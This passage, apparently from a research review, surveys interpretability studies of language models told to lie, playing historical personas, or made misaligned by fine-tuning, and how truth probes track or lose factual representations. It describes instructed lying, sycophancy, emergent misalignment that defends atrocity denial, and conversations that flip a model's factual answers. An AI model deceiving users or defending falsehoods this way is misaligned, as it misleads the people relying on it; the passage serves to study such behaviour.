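Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, returned to plain instructions and examined newer models in more detail. Their neutral prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant and should judge a statement by answering only "True" or "False". The truthful prompt added that the model was honest and must judge the statement correctly, while the deceptive prompt added that it was dishonest and must judge the statement incorrectly. They tested the behaviour of seven models. The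 figures below are percentages of correct answers, so a model that followed the deceptive prompt perfectly would score 0.

| Model | Neutral prompt, simple statements | Deceptive prompt, simple statements | Deceptive prompt, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 16 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96 | 49 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94 | 60 | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98 | 60 | 69 |
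| Qwen2.5-7B | 97 | 79 | 86 |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 92 | 61 |

Long and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that all these models readily follow deceptive instructions. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B lied reliably about simple statements, and both did so much less often when the statement contained a "not". Mistral-7B mostly didn't follow the instruction on simple statements. Gemma-2-2B stayed close to 50% on almost every kind of statement, as a model would if it gave the same answer every time. The 70-billion-parameter Llama followed the instruction much less often than Llama-3.1-8B.

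Long and colleagues sensibly chose the two models that followed the instruction most often for their internal analysis. Activations from Mistral-7B under this prompt would mostly have come from truthful answers.

### Does separability show that the truth survives?

Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and prompt to predict the answer that the model had been instructed to give. Accuracy was at chance in the early layers and peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma. Under the deceptive prompt, the best accuracy in their layer-by-layer tables is 80% for Llama and 87% for Gemma. They reason that the model's factual signal is preserved, since "a single mid-layer hyper-plane" (the boundary a probe draws between "true" and "false") predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. They suggest that lying comes from a later change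 in which word the model selects.

The experiment doesn't support that inference, because it fitted a separate boundary for each of the three prompts. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so training a probe to predict it gives the same result, with the same accuracy, as training a probe on truth and then reversing the sign of every weight. In the earlier toy example, true statements scored +2 and false ones −2 on the original truth direction. The new probe can reverse the original weights if the instruction to lie leaves these scores alone, or keep them if the instruction swaps the scores. Its accuracy is 100% either way, so we can't tell from it whether the truth direction survived or reversed.

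If a single boundary predicted the instructed answer under all three prompts, that would support the opposite conclusion, because the boundary would be tracking the answer rather than the truth. Anyone who used it as a truth detector would misclassify every lie.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, provide more direct evidence from the same setting that the truth is still available inside the model under a deceptive prompt. They labelled statements by their actual truth. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, their truth direction separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98 under the deceptive prompt. In a sample of 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times and was right 40% of the time, so this separation can hardly have come just from reversing the model's answers.

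It is less clear whether the model was using the truth direction. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole direction from the activations, 18% of the answers changed. They also used an SAE to find 16 features that both contributed to the probe and influenced the model's output. Removing these features changed 90 of the 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The direction does affect the output, but removing these features did not make the model more honest.

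### Separating the truth from the required answer

Campbell and colleagues' transfer test has a related problem. Under an honest prompt, the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained under that prompt could be detecting either. If it detects the answer the model is supposed to give, it will fail under a lying prompt even when the model still fully represents the true answer.

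*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to test whether a model told to lie still represents the true answer. The system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a letter, and which letter stands for which value changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the upcoming letter.

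Some of the models learned to deceive through rewards, and others were only instructed to. Instructed Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals on 80% of trials. A truth probe trained only on ally trials had an AUC of 0.015 on rival trials, which looks like an almost perfect reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of trial, always with the true value as the label, had an AUC of 1 on the same activations. For instructed Qwen2.5-14B, which lied on 94% of rival trials, the two AUCs were 0.019 and 1.

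The second probe can't have worked by combining the required answer with the user's role. The true value equals the required answer for an ally but is the opposite for a rival, and no weighted sum of role and answer produces that pattern. The network must therefore represent something besides these two, and the obvious candidate is the true value itself.

The secret value represented inside the model may be only a copy of the prompt, since the game states it outright. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to infer the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to an AUC of 1, so the network seems to have computed the value instead of copying it. But the models lied less reliably in this version, and in one repetition Gemma lied to rivals only 55% of the time.

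The way a researcher fits a probe can create an apparent reversal. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each wording. On rival trials, the AUC of these retrained probes ranged from 0.08 to 1. A single probe, trained on a reference prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1 for all 14 wordings. For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.08 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified the ally trials perfectly.

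### Where does the model settle on the lie?

Based on their probe results, Long and colleagues suggested that the deceptive prompt changes word selection late in the model, but in their SAE analysis they found the main shift in the early-to-middle layers.

The SAE analysis averaged each feature's activation over a whole dataset, separately for each prompt. It then compared the averages for the deceptive and truthful prompts by distance, cosine similarity, and overlap (the number of features active under both prompts divided by the number active under either). In Llama, all three measures changed most sharply at around layers 10 to 15. In Gemma, the shift came later and peaked at layer 21. The truthful and neutral prompts remained close throughout, with cosine similarities above 0.95 and overlaps above 0.80, so not every change of wording produces such a shift.

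These averages combine true and false statements, so a feature that responds to the instruction to lie would shift them even if the difference between true and false statements stayed the same. The SAE results are therefore consistent with the network first representing the instruction and then applying it to the fact. They don't show that the truth direction itself has changed, although Long and colleagues suggest this when they describe a reorientation of the "truth axis".

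Causal experiments in the same Llama model also point to the middle layers. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) asked it to lie when answering open questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. They used the logit lens, which converts activations at an intermediate layer into the words they would produce if the network stopped there. Possible lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared at the formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's reply, before the model had written anything.

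Huan and colleagues then blocked parts of the network to see which ones were necessary for lying. The formatting tokens drew on the subject of the question at around layer 10 and on the instruction to lie at around layers 11 and 12. The final token collected the result at around layer 13. Long and colleagues saw the sharpest SAE shift in these same layers. On questions that the model normally answered correctly, setting 12 of its 1,024 attention heads to zero reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. Unlike patching, this adds nothing from an honest run, so the rest of the network could still produce the correct answer. But removing the heads may only have stopped the model from acting on the instruction, so that it answered as if it had not been told to lie.

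In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly testing the estimate-then-negate account. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for false statements from those for true ones, which gave one direction under an honest prompt and another under a lying prompt. They kept only the trials in which the model had followed its instruction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were roughly parallel at the layers where truth first became readable, perpendicular in the middle layers, and nearly opposite in the later ones. The pattern held across 156 wordings of the instruction to lie. They also tested OLMo and Qwen models.

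Yang and colleagues then patched activations from lying runs into honest ones. A few middle-layer attention heads had a large effect on the model's answers, and patching the most influential heads together also rotated the truth direction towards its position in the lying run. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude only that the lie and the rotation share some cause, since the heads could produce each of them independently.

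A similar rotation appeared when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view. That task involves no lying, so a reversal in the later layers is not specific to deception. It may occur whenever a network computes one value and has to report its opposite. The late direction would then represent the answer the model gives, as the ally-trained probes in Jayabahu's game suggest, while the truth remains readable in another direction.

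Campbell and colleagues' results also make it easier to reconcile Long and colleagues' two claims. In the 80-layer model they studied, the attention layers that contributed most directly to the choice between "True" and "False" were layers 45 to 75, well after the reversal at layers 19 to 23. The late layers seem to output an answer that earlier layers have already determined, so the favoured word can change late even if the switch from truth to lie happens earlier.

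### Larger and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the closest replication used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama as Long and colleagues. The evidence for larger models is less direct. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for attention heads involved in both instructed lying and sycophancy, in seven models up to Llama-3.3-70B. Other tests had linked the sycophancy heads to the detection of false statements. In Llama-3.3-70B, 26 of the 72 most important heads for lying were also among the 72 most important for sycophancy, when about one would be expected by chance. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the overlap was smaller, at 10 of 40.

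Pandey takes the shared heads as evidence that a model detects that a statement is false and outputs it anyway, but the same heads can carry different information. When models agreed with users on matters of opinion, they used many of the same heads but wrote to a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors. The shared heads also mattered much less for instructed lying in Llama-3.3-70B, where their direct effect on the output was about 6 times that of other heads, compared with more than 1,700 times for judging plain false statements.

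*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes a small test in which Qwen3.5-27B and one other model had to decide from a customer's record whether the customer was entitled to something. At the customer's question, the internal signal for "entitled" was similar whether the prompt called for honesty or deception. At the first token of the decision, the signal was lower under the deceptive prompt. In Qwen, the signal at the question also distinguished customers who were entitled from those who weren't. As in the smaller models, the fact was readable first and the effect of the instruction appeared later, but the test didn't establish that the signal caused the deceptive answer.

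## Does playing a character change what the model represents as true?

A model told to lie only has to reverse its answers, but a model playing Charles Darwin needs a whole outlook in which species evolve, nobody has heard of DNA, and light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. A model that maintains such an outlook might start to process "the aether transmits light" much as it processes true sentences. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with historical figures because it is often unclear what a fictional character like Voldemort believes. Researchers know roughly what a historical figure believed, and they can choose errors that a modern model reliably recognizes.

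### Two kinds of false claim

Ten of their 15 characters were real people, including Herodotus, Ada Lovelace, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon. (Aristotle, their opening example, is not among them.) The other five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer, which made the results depend less on any one person's biography. For each character, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 short statements in each of several categories. Half concerned the character's own field and half the general knowledge of the period. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin:

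| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The experiment rests mainly on the two kinds of false claim. An "era belief" here is a claim that is false today but that the character believed. A "matched falsehood" is a false claim on a similar topic that the character would also have rejected. If a role prompt shifted every score by the same amount, as a change of format can, both kinds would move together. The measure is therefore the difference between their movements, which Sturgeon and colleagues call the protection gap:

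protection gap = change in score (era beliefs) − change in score (matched falsehoods)

They measured both changes against the same model without a persona. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and they repeated the key tests on Qwen 3 8B.

Two of their methods don't change the weights. One is a detailed role prompt like the one for Darwin. The other puts up to 32 first-person biographical questions and answers in the context without naming the character, so the model has to infer who is speaking. Berczi, who helped develop this method, describes it as largely role-play, because models work out that the user wants them to adopt a persona.

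The role prompts got Llama to answer in character. It did so every time when asked for its name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in its life. Its answers to open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, averaged 59 out of 100 for how fully they were in character, compared with about 5 without a persona. The biographical pairs were much less reliable. With all 32 pairs, the model took on the right identity in 50% of its answers, with rates of 80% to 100% for the more famous characters and 0% for some obscure ones.

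Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's turn and computed the probe scores from the activations at its last token. The scores therefore reflect how a model playing a character processes someone else's claim. When they put the statements in the model's own turn, the results did not change significantly.

### Scores fell, but least for the character's beliefs

At layer 56 of Llama, the role prompts produced a protection gap of +0.86 in raw probe units, and the 32 biographical pairs produced a gap of +0.46. Both gaps were positive for all 15 characters. So a role affects how the model scores false claims, and the effect depends on whether the character believed them.

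A positive gap doesn't mean that the era beliefs moved towards "true", however. Sturgeon and colleagues break the changes down by category at layer 30:

| Statements | Change in raw score under the role prompt |
|---|---|
| Simple facts, true in any era | −2.38 |
| Trivially false claims | −1.99 |
| Matched falsehoods | −1.88 |
| Modern facts unknown to the character | −1.73 |
| True claims the character would accept | −1.61 |
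| Era beliefs | −0.91 |

Scores fell for every group of statements, including simple facts. The era beliefs fell least, giving a gap of −0.91 − (−1.88) = +0.97 at this layer, but they still ended up further on the false side than they began. Most of the movement looks like the constant shift in the earlier toy example. The distance between simple facts and trivially false claims shrank by 0.39, while the distance between the character's true beliefs and the matched falsehoods grew by 0.27, so the prompt didn't consistently reduce the separation between true and false statements.

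The probe did not transfer to the chat format at some layers, including layer 30, so this breakdown is weaker evidence than the gap at layer 56, where the probe did transfer. The breakdown is useful mainly for showing how a gap can be positive when no category rises.

If the model had completely adopted Darwin's outlook, it should also have represented truths he would have rejected, such as continental drift, as less true. Sturgeon and colleagues compared these with truths the character would have accepted and found no significant difference under any prompt. The two sets of truths weren't matched by topic, so this is a weaker test than the main one. The researchers suggest that it may be easier for a model to represent what a person believed than everything that person would have denied.

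The network represents the beliefs of a historical period in some form. A probe trained to distinguish those beliefs from matched falsehoods was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). Some of that accuracy may come from wording, since Claude wrote the two sets of statements under different instructions. But a model with access to such a signal could work out what Darwin would say about the aether without changing its representation of whether the aether exists.

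### How large is the gap?

The size of Llama's +0.86 gap is hard to judge because raw probe units have no fixed size. On the calibrated scale from false (0) to true (1), the role prompts' gap in Qwen was only +0.033, and it was positive for 9 of the 15 characters. The Llama gap is probably small too. For one of the trained versions of Llama, discussed below, Sturgeon and colleagues report a layer 56 gap of 0.56 in raw units and 0.04 on the calibrated scale. If both numbers come from the original probe, a raw gap of 0.86 corresponds to about 0.06 on the calibrated scale.

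The size of the gap also depends heavily on the layer. An earlier data release from the same project, *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), gives raw gaps of +2.56 for the biographical pairs, +2.07 for role prompts and +0.55 for fine-tuning on the character's answers, all at layer 20 of Qwen. In the later version, which uses layer 24 and the calibrated scale, fine-tuning has the largest gap (+0.089) and the other two are tied at +0.033. The gaps are positive in both versions, but the methods rank differently.

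In Llama, only part of the effect comes from the particular character. At layer 30, the right character's biographical pairs gave a gap of +0.88, pairs drawn at random from the other 14 characters gave +0.67, and general knowledge about subjects such as Antarctica gave about +0.35. Almost any biographical material from the past seems to shift Llama somewhat towards old beliefs, and the right biography adds a little more. In Qwen, only the right character's pairs produced a positive gap. These controls apply to the biographical pairs, not to role prompts. Scoring Darwin's beliefs under a role prompt for Thucydides would show how much of the +0.86 depends on the character named in the prompt.

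Sturgeon and colleagues scored the role prompts with the original probe, reasoning that a prompt leaves the weights unchanged and only fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction. But in the experiments on instructed lying, the truth direction could rotate, and even reverse, without any change to the weights. The original probe could therefore miss part of what a role prompt does. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a new probe on a fine-tuned Darwin in its normal chat setting and found a comparable gap. This is some reassurance, but it covers only one character, created by fine-tuning rather than prompting.

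### Defending a claim and reasoning from it

Sturgeon and colleagues also ran two tests that use only the text the model writes. They adapted both from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of how deeply a model can come to believe a false fact that researchers supply. Slocum and colleagues look for three signs of deep belief: the model uses the fact in related tasks, it maintains the fact under pressure, and its activations for the fact resemble those for things it really knows.

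In the challenge test, the experimenters write a false claim into the conversation as though the model had just made it. The user then replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model decides whether the next answer defends the claim, retracts it, hedges or makes no sense. In the generalization test, the user instead asks a question whose answer depends on the claim, and the judge decides whether the model's reasoning is consistent with the claim being true. Hedged answers don't count as successes in either test, so a low defence rate can reflect hedging as well as open retraction.

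The models defended beliefs from their character's era more often when the character was created through more intensive methods, but they almost never defended matched falsehoods. Role-prompted models defended era beliefs least often, below even a fine-tuned version that defended only 14% of them. A model could also give up a belief while staying in character. In one exchange, the fine-tuned Darwin had asserted that the aether pervades all space. When challenged, he answered "I confess I am no physicist" and withdrew the claim as beyond his competence.

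Slocum and colleagues found a similar weakness when they put false facts directly into the prompt. They tested 24 facts, ranging from invented news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, mainly on the same Llama 3.3 70B. To give prompting a fair chance, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the most effective one. The prompted model readily used most of the facts, even on questions only indirectly related to them. For example, one false fact was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, and a test question asked for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at that temperature.

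When challenged, the model often stopped treating the false facts in its prompt as true. Slocum and colleagues told it to answer from common sense and first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed a false fact, or had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompting lost much of its effect in all three cases. A model can reason from a claim simply because the prompt supplied it, so this reasoning is weaker evidence of belief than defending the claim.

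Slocum and colleagues found that standard truth probes tended to classify the prompted false facts as true, whereas in the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, the Darwin prompt barely changed the probe results for beliefs of his era. The difference most likely comes from the content of the prompts. A prompt about cakes states a false baking temperature and argues for it, while the Darwin prompt never mentions the aether. A truth probe may respond partly to what the surrounding text presents as true, which is close to the worry Marks and Tegmark raised about common belief. Slocum and colleagues then gave a model 20 false and 20 true facts and trained new probes to tell them apart. These probes identified most of the false facts held out of training, so the model's activations still differed between true and false facts in a way the standard probes had missed.

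Newer work suggests that a model's training affects how much a prompt can change what the model represents internally. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts in a labelled field of Qwen3-8B's system prompt. They read the middle layers with a Jacobian lens, a refined version of the logit lens, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect" in the readout. In the unmodified model, these words appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. On simple questions, that model acted on the false fact without attributing it to the prompt only 9% of the time.

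Sutradhar and Roger then fine-tuned the model on documents about 10,000 false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the prompt. Afterwards, the model acted on new facts as if they were its own knowledge 86% of the time, and words for falsehood almost disappeared from the lens. But it still abandoned a fact under repeated questioning more often than a model trained on that fact alone. Prompts may therefore have a shallow effect on today's chat models partly because of how developers train those models.

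### Three kinds of training

Role prompts had a small effect in these tests. To check whether the tests could detect a large one, Sturgeon and colleagues compared role prompts with three kinds of training that change the model's weights.

Persona fine-tuning used 300 questions answered in character by another model, Claude Sonnet 4. The fine-tuned model kept its role prompt during testing.

For character training, which builds a persona into the weights more thoroughly, the researchers used a published method, Open Character Training. They wrote a short constitution for each character, describing its voice and worldview. DeepSeek v4 then answered questions according to the constitution, and the researchers trained the model to favor those answers over its own out-of-character ones. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on descriptions of itself it had written in character.

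The third kind, emergent misalignment, was not aimed at any character. It is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case about 7,000 pieces of bad medical advice. Of the resulting Llama model's sampled answers to open-ended questions, 6% were misaligned, up from 0%. Sturgeon and colleagues tested the model with 200 pairs of true and false statements on each of 13 subjects, including denial of historical atrocities, conspiracy theories, crime, domination by AI, and harmless facts such as capital cities.

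For Llama, the headline results are these:

| Training | Movement towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning raised the model's average score for being in character on open questions to 87 out of 100, from 59 under the role prompt alone. Yet its era beliefs hardly changed, and it seldom defended them. The same fine-tuned models defended 65% of the true claims they had asserted, so they were not just reluctant to defend claims in general.

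These persona models also defended a statement more often when its probe score was higher. Among 1,800 era beliefs, they defended about 7% of those scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it. The correlation was weak (r = 0.21, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in defence), but it appeared for 14 of the 15 characters. It could have arisen because more plausible errors both score higher and are easier to defend. When Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the score with the amount by which training had changed it, the correlation was still 0.15. These correlations don't show that the truth direction affects whether the model backs down. Testing that would require an experiment that removes the direction.

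Character training had a much larger effect on behaviour. The effect was weaker in Qwen than in Llama, but Qwen still defended 42% of its era beliefs and reasoned from 54% of them. Unlike role prompts and persona fine-tuning, character training also lowered the scores of modern truths that the character would have rejected, slightly in Qwen and more clearly in Llama.

### Are the three lifts comparable?

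The order of the movement column is easy to remember, but its three numbers don't measure quite the same thing.

Sturgeon and colleagues present the +0.124 for character training as a lift, meaning the change in the era beliefs themselves, but it matches their protection gap at layer 30. That gap is the lift minus the change in matched falsehoods. The corresponding number for Qwen, +0.089, also appears as a lift in their main results and as a gap in the appendix. The two measures can differ considerably. If era beliefs rose by 0.07 and matched falsehoods fell by 0.05, the lift would be 0.07 but the gap would be 0.12. It is fairer to compare gaps with gaps. In Qwen, with probes retrained on each model, the gap was +0.089 for character training and +0.047 for persona fine-tuning, so character training, the heavier method, still has the larger effect.

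The choice of probe matters even more. At layer 56 of the character-trained Llama, a retrained probe gave a gap of +0.20 and the original probe gave +0.04. When Sturgeon and colleagues kept the original direction but reset the 0 and 1 of the scale using the trained model's own true and false statements, the gap was +0.39. To check whether the retrained probe was only detecting a difference in topic between era beliefs and matched falsehoods, they removed the direction that separates the two. This left 61% of the gap in Llama and 78% in Qwen. Character training does seem to move the representation of truth, but the size of the shift is very uncertain because reasonable ways of measuring it give results that differ tenfold.

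The +0.28 for emergent misalignment is the average for only the two subjects, out of 13, that shifted most, which were denial of atrocities (+0.29) and praise for the people who committed them (+0.27). Across all 13 subjects, the average in Llama works out at about +0.11, and the harmless factual claims barely moved (+0.01). The behavioural rates of 56% and 82%, however, cover every subject.

The misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including harmless ones like "Paris is the capital of Germany", but the probe found almost no change in how Llama represented those harmless claims. Within each category, a statement's probe score also didn't predict whether the misaligned model would defend it (r = −0.05). The 56% therefore doesn't independently confirm the +0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues treat the challenge test as a measure of the model's commitment to whatever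 it has asserted.

The misaligned Llama defended 55% of its false claims but only 35% of the true ones it had asserted, while the ordinary model defended true claims more often than false ones. As they argue, this rules out a general refusal to back down. But it also fits a simpler account, in which training on bad advice taught the model to stick to bad answers. That habit could lead it to defend false claims about harmless facts without any change in what it represents as true.

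The persona and misalignment lifts also come from different statements. An old scientific theory is a respectable kind of error, and Llama's era beliefs already scored roughly 0.38 on the calibrated scale before persona fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised them to 0.43, still below the midpoint and well short of the 0.86 for true claims that the character would accept. The misalignment lift comes from claims about atrocities, which are morally loaded, and a model's safety training probably affects how it processes them. The persona lift also appears to be a reading from layer 30, whereas the misalignment lift comes from layer 56.

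Sturgeon and colleagues removed some of these differences in a further test. They trained a persona of Ada Lovelace with the same settings and number of examples as a misaligned model, and read both at the same layer. In Llama, with about 7,000 examples, the lift was +0.17 for Lovelace and +0.44 for the misaligned model. The Lovelace persona defended its claims 3% of the time, and the misaligned model did so 46% of the time. In the smaller Qwen, with 4,000 examples, Lovelace had the larger lift (+0.07 compared with +0.03), but both were close to zero. More training therefore doesn't explain the difference in Llama, but the test used only one character, and the two lifts still came from different statements.

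### How far the truth direction rotates

Training can also rotate the truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the original probe's direction with that of a probe retrained on each model. For the misaligned models, the cosine between the two directions was 0.58 in Llama, 0.49 in Qwen 3 8B and 0.35 in Qwen 2.5 14B. For persona fine-tuning in Llama, they report 0.97, which means almost no rotation.

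The difference is smaller when both cosines come from the same layer. The 0.97 for persona fine-tuning comes from layer 30, where the direction rotated by about 14 degrees. The 0.58 for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56, where it rotated by about 55 degrees. At layer 56, the cosine for persona fine-tuning is 0.82, a rotation of about 35 degrees. So misalignment training still rotates the direction more at that layer, but persona fine-tuning also rotates it noticeably.

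The main analysis used a separate probe for each model, so a rotation of that size might itself have created the misalignment lift. To rule this out, Sturgeon and colleagues scored the misaligned models with the original probe and scale. The lift for atrocity denial grew from +0.29 to +0.48 in Llama, and it also grew in both Qwen models. The misalignment training therefore moved these claims towards "true" along the direction that the model had used before.

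### How robust is the misalignment result?

One of the three misaligned models, Qwen 2.5 14B, came from another group, Turner and colleagues, who released it in 2025. It showed the largest lift for atrocity denial of the three, at +0.41, so the effect is not limited to models that Sturgeon and colleagues trained for the purpose.

The effect doesn't depend on medical advice either. When the same Qwen model was fine-tuned on insecure computer code, which contains no claims about history, it gave misaligned answers only 1.3% of the time, yet the lift for atrocity denial was +0.23. In the same model, claims in favour of AI domination moved 0.36 towards "false", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had accepted a generally villainous outlook.

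In Llama, more misalignment training produced larger lifts. A version trained on three harmful datasets gave misaligned answers 38% of the time and had a lift of +0.51 for the claims about atrocities. Part of that increase was a general shift, since the harmless control statements rose too. The version trained only on medical advice is still the clearest case, because its controls stayed near zero.

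The work on implanted facts is separate evidence that changing a model's weights can alter what it represents as true more deeply than prompting does. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treated one false claim as true. The models usually maintained the claim through debate and self-criticism, unless it was among the most absurd. But those documents taught the false claim directly. The claims whose representations shifted in emergent misalignment were absent from the training data, so that shift must have a different explanation.

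Sturgeon and colleagues hypothesize that a historical persona already exists in the network as a role, which a prompt or light fine-tuning can call up without disturbing modern knowledge. Misalignment training may instead alter associations among harm, authority and truth that many personas share. This would fit the persona selection model, but they don't identify a mechanism, and they acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The probes were also trained on falsehoods less plausible than an obsolete theory of light.

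The tests also cover a limited kind of role-play. The model was given each statement separately, after a prompt or a set of biographical pairs, and the challenges lasted a single turn. Long role-play conversations give the model much more in-character text to build on, and other researchers have seen a probe's factuality scores reverse in them.

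## Why do other experiments find that the representation of fact reverses?

The Darwin role prompt lowered the probe scores of true and false statements together and kept most of the distance between them. Lampinen, Li and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), which mainly studied Gemma 3 27B. By the end of some conversations, false answers to questions about the topic discussed scored as more factual than true ones.

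Their probe scores answers instead of statements. They collected yes/no questions and ran each one through the model twice, once with "Yes" written in as the model's reply and once with "No", and saved the activations at that one-word reply. This gave them a factual and a non-factual reply to every question, whichever one the model would have chosen. The general questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed by favouring one word. Lampinen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 90% of the general questions and summarized its scores on any set of questions as a margin:

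margin = sum over all questions of [score(factual reply) − score(non-factual reply)]

If "No" scores +2 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 4 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both scores by 5, the question still adds 4, so a constant shift like the one seen under role prompts doesn't change the margin. The margin becomes negative only when the non-factual replies score higher overall than the factual ones.

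### Opposite day

In the first test, a short game, the user announces that today is opposite day and that the model should give the opposite of every real answer. The scripted reply obeys by denying that it is opposite day. Two examples follow, including one where the model says that the Earth is larger than the Sun. With these three exchanges in the context, Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The margin on held-out questions shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. A second direction, for ethical and unethical answers, also reversed. Both reversals also occurred in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

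Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the probe had found something closer to "the right answer to give here". In ordinary chat, that is nearly always the factual answer, because post-training encourages models to answer factually. They don't conclude that the model had lost track of the facts.

They therefore refitted the probe on general questions, both with and without the opposite-day script, and always labelled the replies by whether they were factually true. A probe that tracked only the expected reply would get about half of this data wrong, as in Jayabahu's training on both allies and rivals. The conversation experiments below use the refitted direction unless noted otherwise.

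### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

In the main experiment, Lampinen and colleagues replayed two finished conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, which Shanahan and Singler published in 2024, a user and a chatbot discuss whether the chatbot is conscious. In the other, written by a language model, the chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras, which are energy centres in some Indian traditions, and eventually calls itself a god. At successive points in each conversation, the researchers added a question, followed by each of its two replies in turn, and read the scores.

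General facts roughly kept their margin throughout. On questions about the conversation's own topic, the margin started out positive and ended up negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as these percentages of correct answers show:

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
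| Model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

By the end of the chakras conversation, Gemma answered every question about chakras wrongly. The probe also scored the wrong answers as more factual than the correct ones, so its scores matched what Gemma said.

The margin reversed in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, following the original user's messages as closely as they could, so the effect doesn't depend on replaying another model's words. The reversal appeared in the first layers where factuality became readable, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted in later layers.

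The labels in the consciousness case are open to question. The researchers counted "No" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences), which some philosophers would dispute. They included the chakras conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous.

It is also unclear whether the true answers were still readable along some other direction. Lampinen and colleagues fitted their probe on general questions and kept it frozen, rather than training a new one on topic questions inside the conversation. A new probe might have succeeded, as one did in Jayabahu's game. But that probe worked because its training data separated the truth from the expected answer, and Lampinen and colleagues had already taken the same precaution. Their probe still worked when the model was instructed to give opposite answers, but not in a conversation about chakras.

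### Playing a part or reading a text?

The conversations both fill the context with unusual claims and make the model the speaker of those claims. Lampinen and colleagues tried to separate the two.

In one experiment, Gemma took each side in turn in a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin on consciousness questions swung back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. By then the context contained both sides of the argument, so its overall content can't explain the swings. The latest message might explain them, since it always argued for the side whose answers had just gained.

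A single exchange could also undo much of the change. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message telling the model that it had been under evaluation and asking it to report any problems with its responses. They also scripted the model's reply, which criticized its earlier answers. The margin on chakra questions then recovered substantially but did not rise above zero. The margin on general-fact questions unexpectedly fell, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

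Stories changed the scores far less than the conversations did. In each case, the user asked for a piece of science fiction and the model's turn supplied it. A story about a civilization living inside the Sun barely changed the scores for related questions, and one about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect. This suggests that a large change requires casting the model as the one making the claims, not just putting them in its context. But there were only two stories, each told in a single exchange and tested with its own questions, so the fictional framing wasn't the only difference from the conversations.

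The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Lampinen and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is size itself or that the smallest model handles long contexts less well.

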